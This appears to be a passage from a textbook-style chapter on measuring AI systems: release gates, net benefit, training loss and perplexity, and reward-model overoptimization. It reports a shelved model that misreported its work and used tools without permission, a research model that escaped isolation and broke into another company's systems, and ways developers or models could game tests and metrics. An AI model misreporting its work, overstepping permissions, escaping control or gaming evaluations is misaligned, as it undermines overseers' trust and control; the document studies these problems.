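A weighted sum could also have rejected the bug, but only if it gave sessions per user a very large weight. Suppose the bug had cut sessions per user by 0.5%, a large effect by Bing's standards. To cancel a 30% rise in revenue, each 1% of sessions would have to count for as much as 60% of revenue. That might be reasonable, because Bing loses all future revenue from a user who leaves. But few managers would set a weight that high, and with a guardrail on sessions they don't need to.

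### When one kind of error costs more than another

A team can sometimes work out a weight by asking a question that is easier to answer. Suppose the support company wants a classifier that predicts which chats the assistant will get wrong, so that staff can take them over. The classifier can miss a chat that goes wrong or hand over one that would have gone fine, and these two mistakes are rarely equally bad.

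Teams often compare classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bad chat a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a team can use it before choosing one, but a deployed classifier needs one.

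Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit for medical predictions, where the decision might be whether to do a biopsy. It starts from the threshold $p_t$, the predicted risk at which acting and not acting seem equally good. If the company sets $p_t$ at 20%, it is willing to hand over five chats to catch one failure. Four unneeded handovers then cost as much as one caught failure is worth, so each counts for a quarter. In general the weight is $p_t/(1-p_t)$, which gives

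$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where $TP$ is the number of failures caught, $FP$ the number of unneeded handovers and $n$ the number of chats.

Suppose the assistant gets 100 of 1,000 chats wrong, and the company has two classifiers that label each chat risky or safe. The broad classifier labels many chats risky, and the narrow one labels only a few.

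| | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Chats handed over | 300 | 100 |
| Failures caught | 95 | 60 |
| Unneeded handovers | 205 | 40 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.072 | 0.056 |

At the 20% threshold, the broad model's net benefit is (95 − 205 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.044. The narrow model's is (60 − 40 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.050, so it is the better choice despite its much lower AUC. The difference is equivalent to about six caught failures per 1,000 chats. Handing over every chat would score −0.125, and handing over none would score zero.

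The broad model gets its AUC from recognising safe chats very well. That helps when handovers are only a small burden, and at a 10% threshold the broad model is clearly better. The two models tie at about 17.5%, so managers who disagree over whether the threshold should be 5% or 15% can still agree on the broad model. Vickers and Elkin's method plots net benefit over a range of thresholds to show whether such disagreements affect the choice.

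AUC also ignores whether the predicted risks are accurate. In the broad model's risky group, about 32% of chats go wrong. If the model predicted half the true risk for every chat, it would give this group 16%, but its ranking, and therefore its AUC, would stay the same. At a 20% threshold, the company would then hand over no chats, and the net benefit would fall to zero.

Net benefit is a weighted sum, so it also assumes a constant trade-off between requirements. If the staff can take only 150 chats per 1,000, the two-hundredth handover does far more harm than the first, so the company needs a limit on handovers as well as a weight.

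### Release gates at AI developers

Companies that build the most capable language models rely heavily on gates. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, which evaluates AI models, lists elements that recur in developers' policies, including conditions for halting development and timetables for testing before, during and after deployment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a gate of this kind. If a model reaches a level of dangerous capability that OpenAI calls High, the company will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because "sufficiently" has no numerical definition, these people in effect set the limit when they judge the model.

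In September 2026 OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want from it. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

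A weighted score could well have favoured release, because the model had improved at the work customers pay for. The two faults may also be connected to that improvement. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent is more likely to finish the job when it meets an obstacle, and perhaps also more likely to go around a restriction. OpenAI's decision looks more like a gate than the trade-off that "balance" suggests, since the company gave up the gains in capability when the model fell short on alignment.

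A company also cannot assume that alignment improves with every version. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but alignment got worse in the next version.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November post on the company's release requirements, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). OpenAI had tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

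Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and others replay records of real coding work. OpenAI runs these tests early because a model in internal use can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. If the evidence falls short of the standard, the company may stop training or withhold the release. OpenAI therefore needs evidence that a model is safe enough to release, just as a non-inferiority test requires evidence that a new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one.

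A developer that sets its own release criteria can also change them. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. In February, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some revision is sensible, since a framework from 2023 couldn't anticipate every problem of 2026. But outsiders can tell whether a new limit is better or just looser only if the company publishes the old and new limits and explains the change.

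### Testing until a version passes

One objection to gates is that a team can keep testing until a version passes. The chance of an error grows with each attempt, as it does with each extra metric a team tests. If a gate has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe version, and engineers make five attempts with trivial changes and new test cases between them, the chance of at least one pass is about 23%.

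Gates add to the temptation because they also block good versions. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent gates, it passes all four only 41% of the time. A team whose version fails will often be right to blame bad luck, which makes it easy to blame bad luck every time. Larger tests help by raising a good version's chance of passing each gate. If that chance is 95%, the version passes all four gates 81% of the time.

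The company can also limit the number of attempts to pass the release test. If it allows five attempts and an unsafe version has a 1% chance of passing each one, the chance of an unsafe version passing at least once is just under 5%. The FDA's limit on repeating failed tests of medical devices is stricter.

More careful counting won't help if engineers train the model on the behaviour that the gate tests. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the fault, and that developers need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. Barez also wanted independent oversight of release decisions, which would make it harder for a company to drop an inconvenient test.

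OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, which are more informative because the model can't have trained on them. It also warned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the models that followed. Quick success after a failure could mean either that OpenAI fixed the problem or that the model only learned to pass the tests. Results on new tests that played no part in training would be the best way to tell which.

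The objection is sound, but it applies to any rule that a team can test models against repeatedly. Engineers can just as easily adjust a model until its weighted score rises above zero. Gates are somewhat more vulnerable to this because a tiny improvement changes the decision when a model is just below the limit, and even a large improvement elsewhere has no effect, so people will concentrate their effort near the limit.

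### Harm inside a weighted score

Weighted sums face a different objection, which is that a good total can hide serious harm. C has the best score in the support company's table, but a manager who sees only "4.1" won't learn that C makes more than twice as many wrong refund promises as A. At a million chats a month, C would wrongly promise refunds to 5,000 more customers than A, and the company would have to either pay them or disappoint them.

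Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that it hid nothing from the people who chose the weights. Those people decided that four solved problems make up for one wrong promise, and by that standard C does come out ahead. Reporting the four results beside the total would also let everyone else see the harm. This reply is fair when the weights reflect a considered judgement and money or better service can compensate for the harms.

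A weighted total works less well for rare and severe harms. It counts the hundredth wrong promise the same as the first, but a company might absorb a few mistakes and then face a regulator over a hundred. The total also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Faster password resets for some customers can offset the harm to a customer who relied on a refund that never comes, even though the resets don't help that customer.

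Guardrails and gates don't remove this problem entirely. They permit any harm that stays within the limit, and they miss harms that nobody measures, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

For a support assistant, it probably makes sense to combine firm limits on harms the company won't accept in exchange for other gains with weights for the everyday choices between speed, cost and problems solved. If the company excludes C for its wrong refund promises and scores D and E as before, E beats D by 2.8 to 2.7. An experiment with 10,000 customers per version couldn't reliably detect a difference this small, so the company could reasonably choose E for its lower running cost.

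## Training loss as a measure of quality

Any release rule needs metrics, and the loss is usually the first one available. Engineers can compute it throughout training, on any text they choose, without paying anyone to grade answers. But a model with a very low loss can still be the wrong one to deploy, in the simplest case because it has learned to predict the wrong thing.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

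Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used such product at a large academic hospital. The product predicted each patient's medical costs from a year of insurance claims, excluding race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra help.

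The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, since Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

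Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm learned this pattern correctly, and the hospital then treated lower expected cost as lower need. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that without the disparity, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those selected automatically, instead of 17.7%.

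A lower loss would not have fixed this, because the loss compared each prediction with the patient's recorded costs. To test a different target, the researchers trained one new model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions, then looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Among the top 3% of patients | Model trained to predict cost | Model trained to predict chronic conditions |
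|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients' costs | 16.5% | 12.1% |
| Share of all active chronic conditions | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Share who are Black | 14.1% | 26.7% |

Each model does better on its own target, so an engineer who compared them by how well they find expensive patients would pick the first, while a doctor looking for sick patients would pick the second.

A language model is trained to predict the next token that somebody wrote. Suppose a support company trains its assistant on old chats in which staff gave wrong refund advice 5% of the time. A perfect predictor of those chats would also give wrong advice 5% of the time. The loss also penalizes good answers that are worded differently from the stored reply. If the stored reply begins "Your refund" and the model assigns a higher probability to "You'll get your money back", its loss goes up, although the customer would be equally happy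 with either.

### Ten tokens in a thousand

A language model's loss is an average over tokens, and some tokens matter much more than others. In a support chat, a refund amount or the word "not" can decide whether the answer is right. Suppose that version B of the assistant improves on version A by 0.01 nats on each of 990 routine tokens and does worse by 0.5 nats on each of 10 decisive ones. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) The mean loss changes by

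$$\frac{990 \times (-0.01) + 10 \times 0.5}{1000} = -0.0049$$

so B has the better loss. But an extra 0.5 nats multiplies a token's probability by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. The probability of getting all ten decisive tokens right is therefore multiplied by

$$e^{-0.5 \times 10} = e^{-5} \approx 0.007$$

which is 0.7% of its former value. If A gave each decisive token a probability of 0.9, it would write all ten correctly about 35% of the time. B would do so about 0.2% of the time.

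The damage customers would see depends on how the assistant selects each token. B still gives each decisive token a probability of about 0.55, so if the assistant always wrote the most likely token, it would get all ten right. If it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat systems often do, it would almost always get at least one wrong.

The numbers are invented, and a model that predicts text better will usually do better on both kinds of token. Still, tokens don't all improve together. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked the loss on a million unseen tokens across five training runs. The loss on individual tokens often jumped up or down suddenly, and the jumps were surprisingly consistent from run to run. These jumps don't mean that the important tokens are the ones that get worse, but a team can check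 by marking the tokens that matter in its own test text and averaging their loss separately.

### Whether lower loss carries over to tasks

Some of the better evidence for loss as a measure of quality comes from research on what to do when fresh training text runs out. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion fresh tokens. They then added as many as 120 billion more tokens by repeating the data or having another model paraphrase it, and measured loss on five million held-out documents. After they converted each repeated or paraphrased token to its equivalent in fresh tokens, these runs fell on the same line as runs that used every token once. They also report that improvements in validation loss carried over to benchmarks across these training settings.

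So among these models, a lower loss was worth having whether it came from more fresh text, repetition or paraphrase. But the models were all small, shared one architecture and drew their text from one corpus. The researchers tested them all on the same held-out documents, and the comparison covered only pretraining.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* analyzes 19 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. Together, these two variables explained 90% of the variation in scores.

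Among models with equally good base models, later releases scored higher, by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best scores among open models of this type rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace was possible without any improvement in loss. Much of that half presumably came from better post-training, although the release date also reflects everything else that changed over those 18 months. Ivanov is also unsure whether the figure holds for the leading companies' closed models.

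Post-training can reverse which of two models performs better. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints from the same pretraining run, taken after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint was the better base model, but after both were trained to follow instructions, it scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers suggest that long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to later changes, so fine-tuning does more damage to what the model learned in pretraining.

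*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a similar reversal. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Models pretrained with more of it gained more from fine-tuning, so an engineer who chose the setting by the base model's validation loss could have rejected one that led to a better fine-tuned model.

In 2026, researchers also reported mismatches between loss and quality for very deep networks that use Post-LayerNorm, a way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and for chemical language models, which learn from molecules written as strings of symbols. Neither result is very surprising, because two architectures can reach the same average loss by getting different tokens right, and a model can get better at the rules of chemical notation without learning much about which molecules are toxic.

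These findings are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues. If two base models share an architecture, a data source and a test set, and the team will use them without further training, the one with the lower loss is probably better. That inference is weaker if the models differ in architecture or kind of data. It is also weaker if they will be trained further, even if they are otherwise alike, because the loss was measured before that training, which can change which model is better.

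### The argument for perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures with the proposal, despite the help they give competitors. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from pretraining, and other methods mainly harness it.
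2. Pretraining makes a model better at compressing text, and log-perplexity on unseen text measures how well it does so.
3. Log-perplexity therefore tracks the main source of progress in AI.
4. Developers could measure it in a way that allows comparison between companies.
5. It should therefore be a shared metric and inform shared safety standards.

The second step is the most certain because it follows from information theory. A log-perplexity of 0.90 nats means that an ideal code based on the model's predictions would use about 1.3 bits per token. Any knowledge that helps predict the text, from grammar to the purpose of a function, shortens the code.

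The first step is an empirical claim with a fair amount of support. Lorica observes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that lower loss has come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. A benchmark stops separating models once they all score near 100%, but a model can nearly always predict text a little better. OpenAI's engineers have held this view for some time. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team insisted on loss and perplexity over task-based benchmarks as its core metrics.

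However, a correlation between loss and ability across successive models is weak evidence that the two are closely related, because both would have improved over these years anyway. The word "mostly" in Pachocki's account is also imprecise, because the proportion it describes changes over time. Pretraining might have supplied most of the ability of models in 2023 and a smaller part in 2025.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four limitations of perplexity that Pachocki concedes. Perplexity is hard to compare across companies. It is detached from evaluations that people can act on, because people can't tell from a log-perplexity of 0.85 whether a model can break into a bank. It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go.

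Some of any text is unpredictable. No model can predict with certainty which name a programmer will give a variable, for example, so loss can't fall below some floor. The same improvement means more near that floor than far above it. If a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, it has made a quarter of the possible improvement if the floor is 1.6, but only a tenth if the floor is 1.0. Estimating the floor is hard even in a controlled experiment. Qin and colleagues estimated it at 1.35 for their test text, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.6.

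### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

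If loss tracked ability closely, capability scores should have changed pace at about the same time as loss did. METR found no such break in the Epoch index or in its own equivalent, the METR Capability Index. Capability scores had already sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, when companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist dates the break in the Epoch index to the middle or end of 2024, when its slope roughly doubled, and attributes it to OpenAI's models in particular. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss.

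On 5 December, METR published a possible explanation by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. According to Techkoll's summary, models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and improvement here can raise benchmark results while log-perplexity hardly changes. Both capability indices let a model write as much as is useful before it answers. The loss measures one prediction at a time, with no chance for the model to work through a problem or correct a mistake.

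Suppose a task takes 200 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. It finishes without an error in 13% of attempts. If further training teaches it to notice and repair half its errors, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the model finishes 37% of attempts, even though its predictions of ordinary text might be no better than before.

METR's explanation would account for both periods. In 2024, OpenAI's models learned to use long answers well, so capability scores rose without much change in loss. In 2026, better pretraining lowered the loss, and capability scores kept rising at the same pace. But the explanation is a hypothesis in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, and it came after the data it explains. A stronger test would measure models on the same tasks with answer length held fixed. Epoch AI has a metric somewhat like this, based on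 a test called WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That metric showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted settings.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had replied to Pachocki the day before METR's note appeared, and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is valuable for research but objects that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

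| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

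The table also contains some evidence for loss as a measure of quality. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the heavy reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Their losses differ by 0.028 per token, which makes the right text about 16 times more probable over a passage of 100 tokens. So a lower loss can bring a real gain in ability, and post-training can bring a larger one that doesn't show up in the loss.

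The first step of Pachocki's argument is therefore too strong a description of recent models. Pretraining may still supply knowledge that reinforcement learning needs. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge. But if engineers can add 22 points to a model's score without changing its loss, the loss can't be a complete measure of what the model can do. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers.

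There is also a dispute about whether the 2026 bend in the loss curve shows that research sped up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated ideas at once. That would produce a steep fall in loss without any sudden increase in the rate of discovery. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the ordinary explanation, which any alternative would have to improve on. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes this difference partly to OpenAI's flatter curve beforehand. A loss curve records how good each finished model was, but measuring the pace of research would also require knowing when researchers found the improvements.

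### Tokenizers, small test sets and gaming

The choice of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can change the loss per token considerably. If one model splits a piece of code into 300 tokens and another splits it into 250, and each has a total loss of 270 nats on it, the first has a loss of 0.90 nats per token and the second 1.08. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

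Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer pieces, the uncorrected figures would understate the progress between those models, and part of the flat stretch before 2026 would be an artefact. Ivanov did adjust for tokenizers, which is one reason to give that analysis some weight despite its small number of models. Comparisons between companies are harder still because Kaplan's and Pachocki's figures come from each company's own code. As oaoage notes, one can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

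OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small, which matters most when two models' losses are close. Suppose the test has 100,000 independent tokens, and the difference between the two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The margin of error on the average difference is then about 0.003 nats. A gap of 0.002, like the one between GPT-4o and o3, could easily be noise, but a fall of 0.156 in a year is too large to be noise.

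A small set can also be unrepresentative, and a larger sample of the same code wouldn't fix that. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their improvement. Ivanov repeated the analysis on web text, code and a mixture of other material and got much the same result each time. That weakens the objection for open models, but OpenAI's training data could have shifted more than the open models' data.

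Developers may game a metric once it has consequences. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. A company would then have a reason to make its loss look high. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model never writes the letter Z. The model can still be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss, which is calculated from the logarithm of that probability, is infinite.

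Auditors would spot that flaw at once, but a milder version might be harder to find. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a model gives each of them a probability of one in a million, its average loss rises by about 0.014. That increase would offset more than seven months of pretraining progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, or about a month at the newer pace.

A company can also raise its loss without meaning to deceive anyone. Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once, which could make it worse at predicting the next token without making it less capable. Kaplan similarly objects that training design and test format can change the loss. A team comparing its own candidate models is instead tempted to lower the loss, and contamination is an easy way to do that.

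### Monitoring, like-for-like comparison and forecasting

Held-out loss is most directly useful while a model is still training. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 passes over the same 75 million tokens of web text. The held-out loss was lowest, at 4.015, on the 16th pass, then rose steadily as the model memorised the text. An engineer watching the held-out loss could have stopped at the 16th pass and skipped the remaining 84.

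Chen and colleagues also made a fair comparison by keeping the architecture, data and test the same and changing only how they presented the training text. When they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, the lowest loss fell to 3.841, and the best combination of methods reached 3.805. Benchmark scores for such small models are noisy, so they would have been a poor way to choose between these versions, and the researchers used them only as supporting evidence.

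Even this test favours some abilities over others. One method trained the model to fill in a gap in the middle of a text, which is useful in a programming assistant. By the 40th pass, that model's loss was higher than the ordinary model's. But the test measured only how well each model predicted the next token from left to right, so a team building a code editor would need to test gap-filling separately.

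Loss is also useful for forecasting, because it changes smoothly with the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. For a model with $N$ parameters that reads $D$ fresh tokens once, Qin and colleagues fitted the formula

$$L = 1.35 + \frac{205}{N^{0.283}} + \frac{16{,}597}{D^{0.435}}$$

The first term is the estimated floor, the second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.71. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss to 2.59, and doubling the data would lower it to 2.53, so an engineer who can do only one should probably double the data.

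The formula is typically off by about 4%, or 0.12 at this level, so it is more useful for large decisions than for fine ones. It also predicts only the loss. Using that loss to predict a model's abilities requires assuming that later models will have the same abilities at a given loss as earlier ones did, which was not true of the four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison.

Pretraining loss may not help the support company choose between versions A and B. If engineers built both from the same base model, the pretraining loss is identical, and the versions differ only in what was done afterwards. The company could compute each finished version's loss on stored chats, but that would favor the one that writes more like the old support staff. Post-training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text but much better at answering customers, so the version with the higher loss might well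 be the one to deploy.

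## Reward scores and user approval as training targets

Post-training can make an assistant much better at answering customers, but it needs a target. For most conversations the target is a reward model's score or user approval, and training can raise either without improving the answers.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it to control something. Goodhart's law now usually takes a simpler form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together:

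- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the score. If an engineer generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest reward score, the reward model has probably overrated it.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the system into a range where the measure and the goal no longer go together. If longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model learns to favour length, and the assistant ends up writing answers far longer than any in those data.
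- Causal: the measure and the goal were correlated, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. Support staff who look up an order usually quote its number, so a reward model may learn to favour order numbers. The assistant can then quote the number without looking anything up.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals manipulates the measure. Spammers, for example, reword their messages until a spam filter lets them through.

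The example about length comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who had seen trained models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Regressional error is the most predictable. Suppose a reply's reward score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. If we measure score and quality from their averages, then

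$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If quality and scoring error have equal variance, a reply that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a team can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores.

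Optimisation does not always make the answers worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the error, or how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

Suppose a reward model scores nearly all replies accurately, but one reply in 10,000 is useless and gets the top score. An engineer who picks the highest-scoring of 10 replies will get a useless one about 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 replies to choose from, that rises to 9.5%, and with 60,000 to 99.8%. Selecting by score therefore improves the answers when the search is modest, but a very large search almost always returns a useless reply.

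### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall in 2022. They needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
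2. The researchers used these choices to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the model's parameters step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely.

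To measure how far optimisation had moved the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the starting model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. If optimisation changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If the starting model chose between two replies with equal probability and the optimised model chooses the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

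Gao and colleagues defined the distance $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted these curves to the gold score, with the starting model at zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constant $a$ controls the initial gain and $b$ controls the harm from over-optimisation. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, best-of-n quality rises to 2.5 at $d = 5$, then falls to its starting value of zero at $d = 10$. The proxy score keeps rising, so a team that tracked only that score would mistake the decline for progress.

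These values describe a very good reward model, since reaching $d = 5$ would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. With $b = 0.25$, quality would peak at $d = 2$, or the best of about 150 answers, a number a team could easily exceed.

The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently. The best-of-n curve always returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement-learning curve at about 2.7 times. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = 4.5$ and reaches zero at $d = 12.2$. But reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point to achieve the same gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

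They suggest that $a$ reflects regressional error and that $b$ mostly reflects extremal error, which occurs when the answers have moved outside the range on which the reward model was trained. In their simple model, regressional error alone could not have made the gold score fall.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

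Larger proxy models had smaller values of $b$. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Engineers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep a model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty only acted like stopping training early, and it didn't improve the answers at any given distance from the starting point. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

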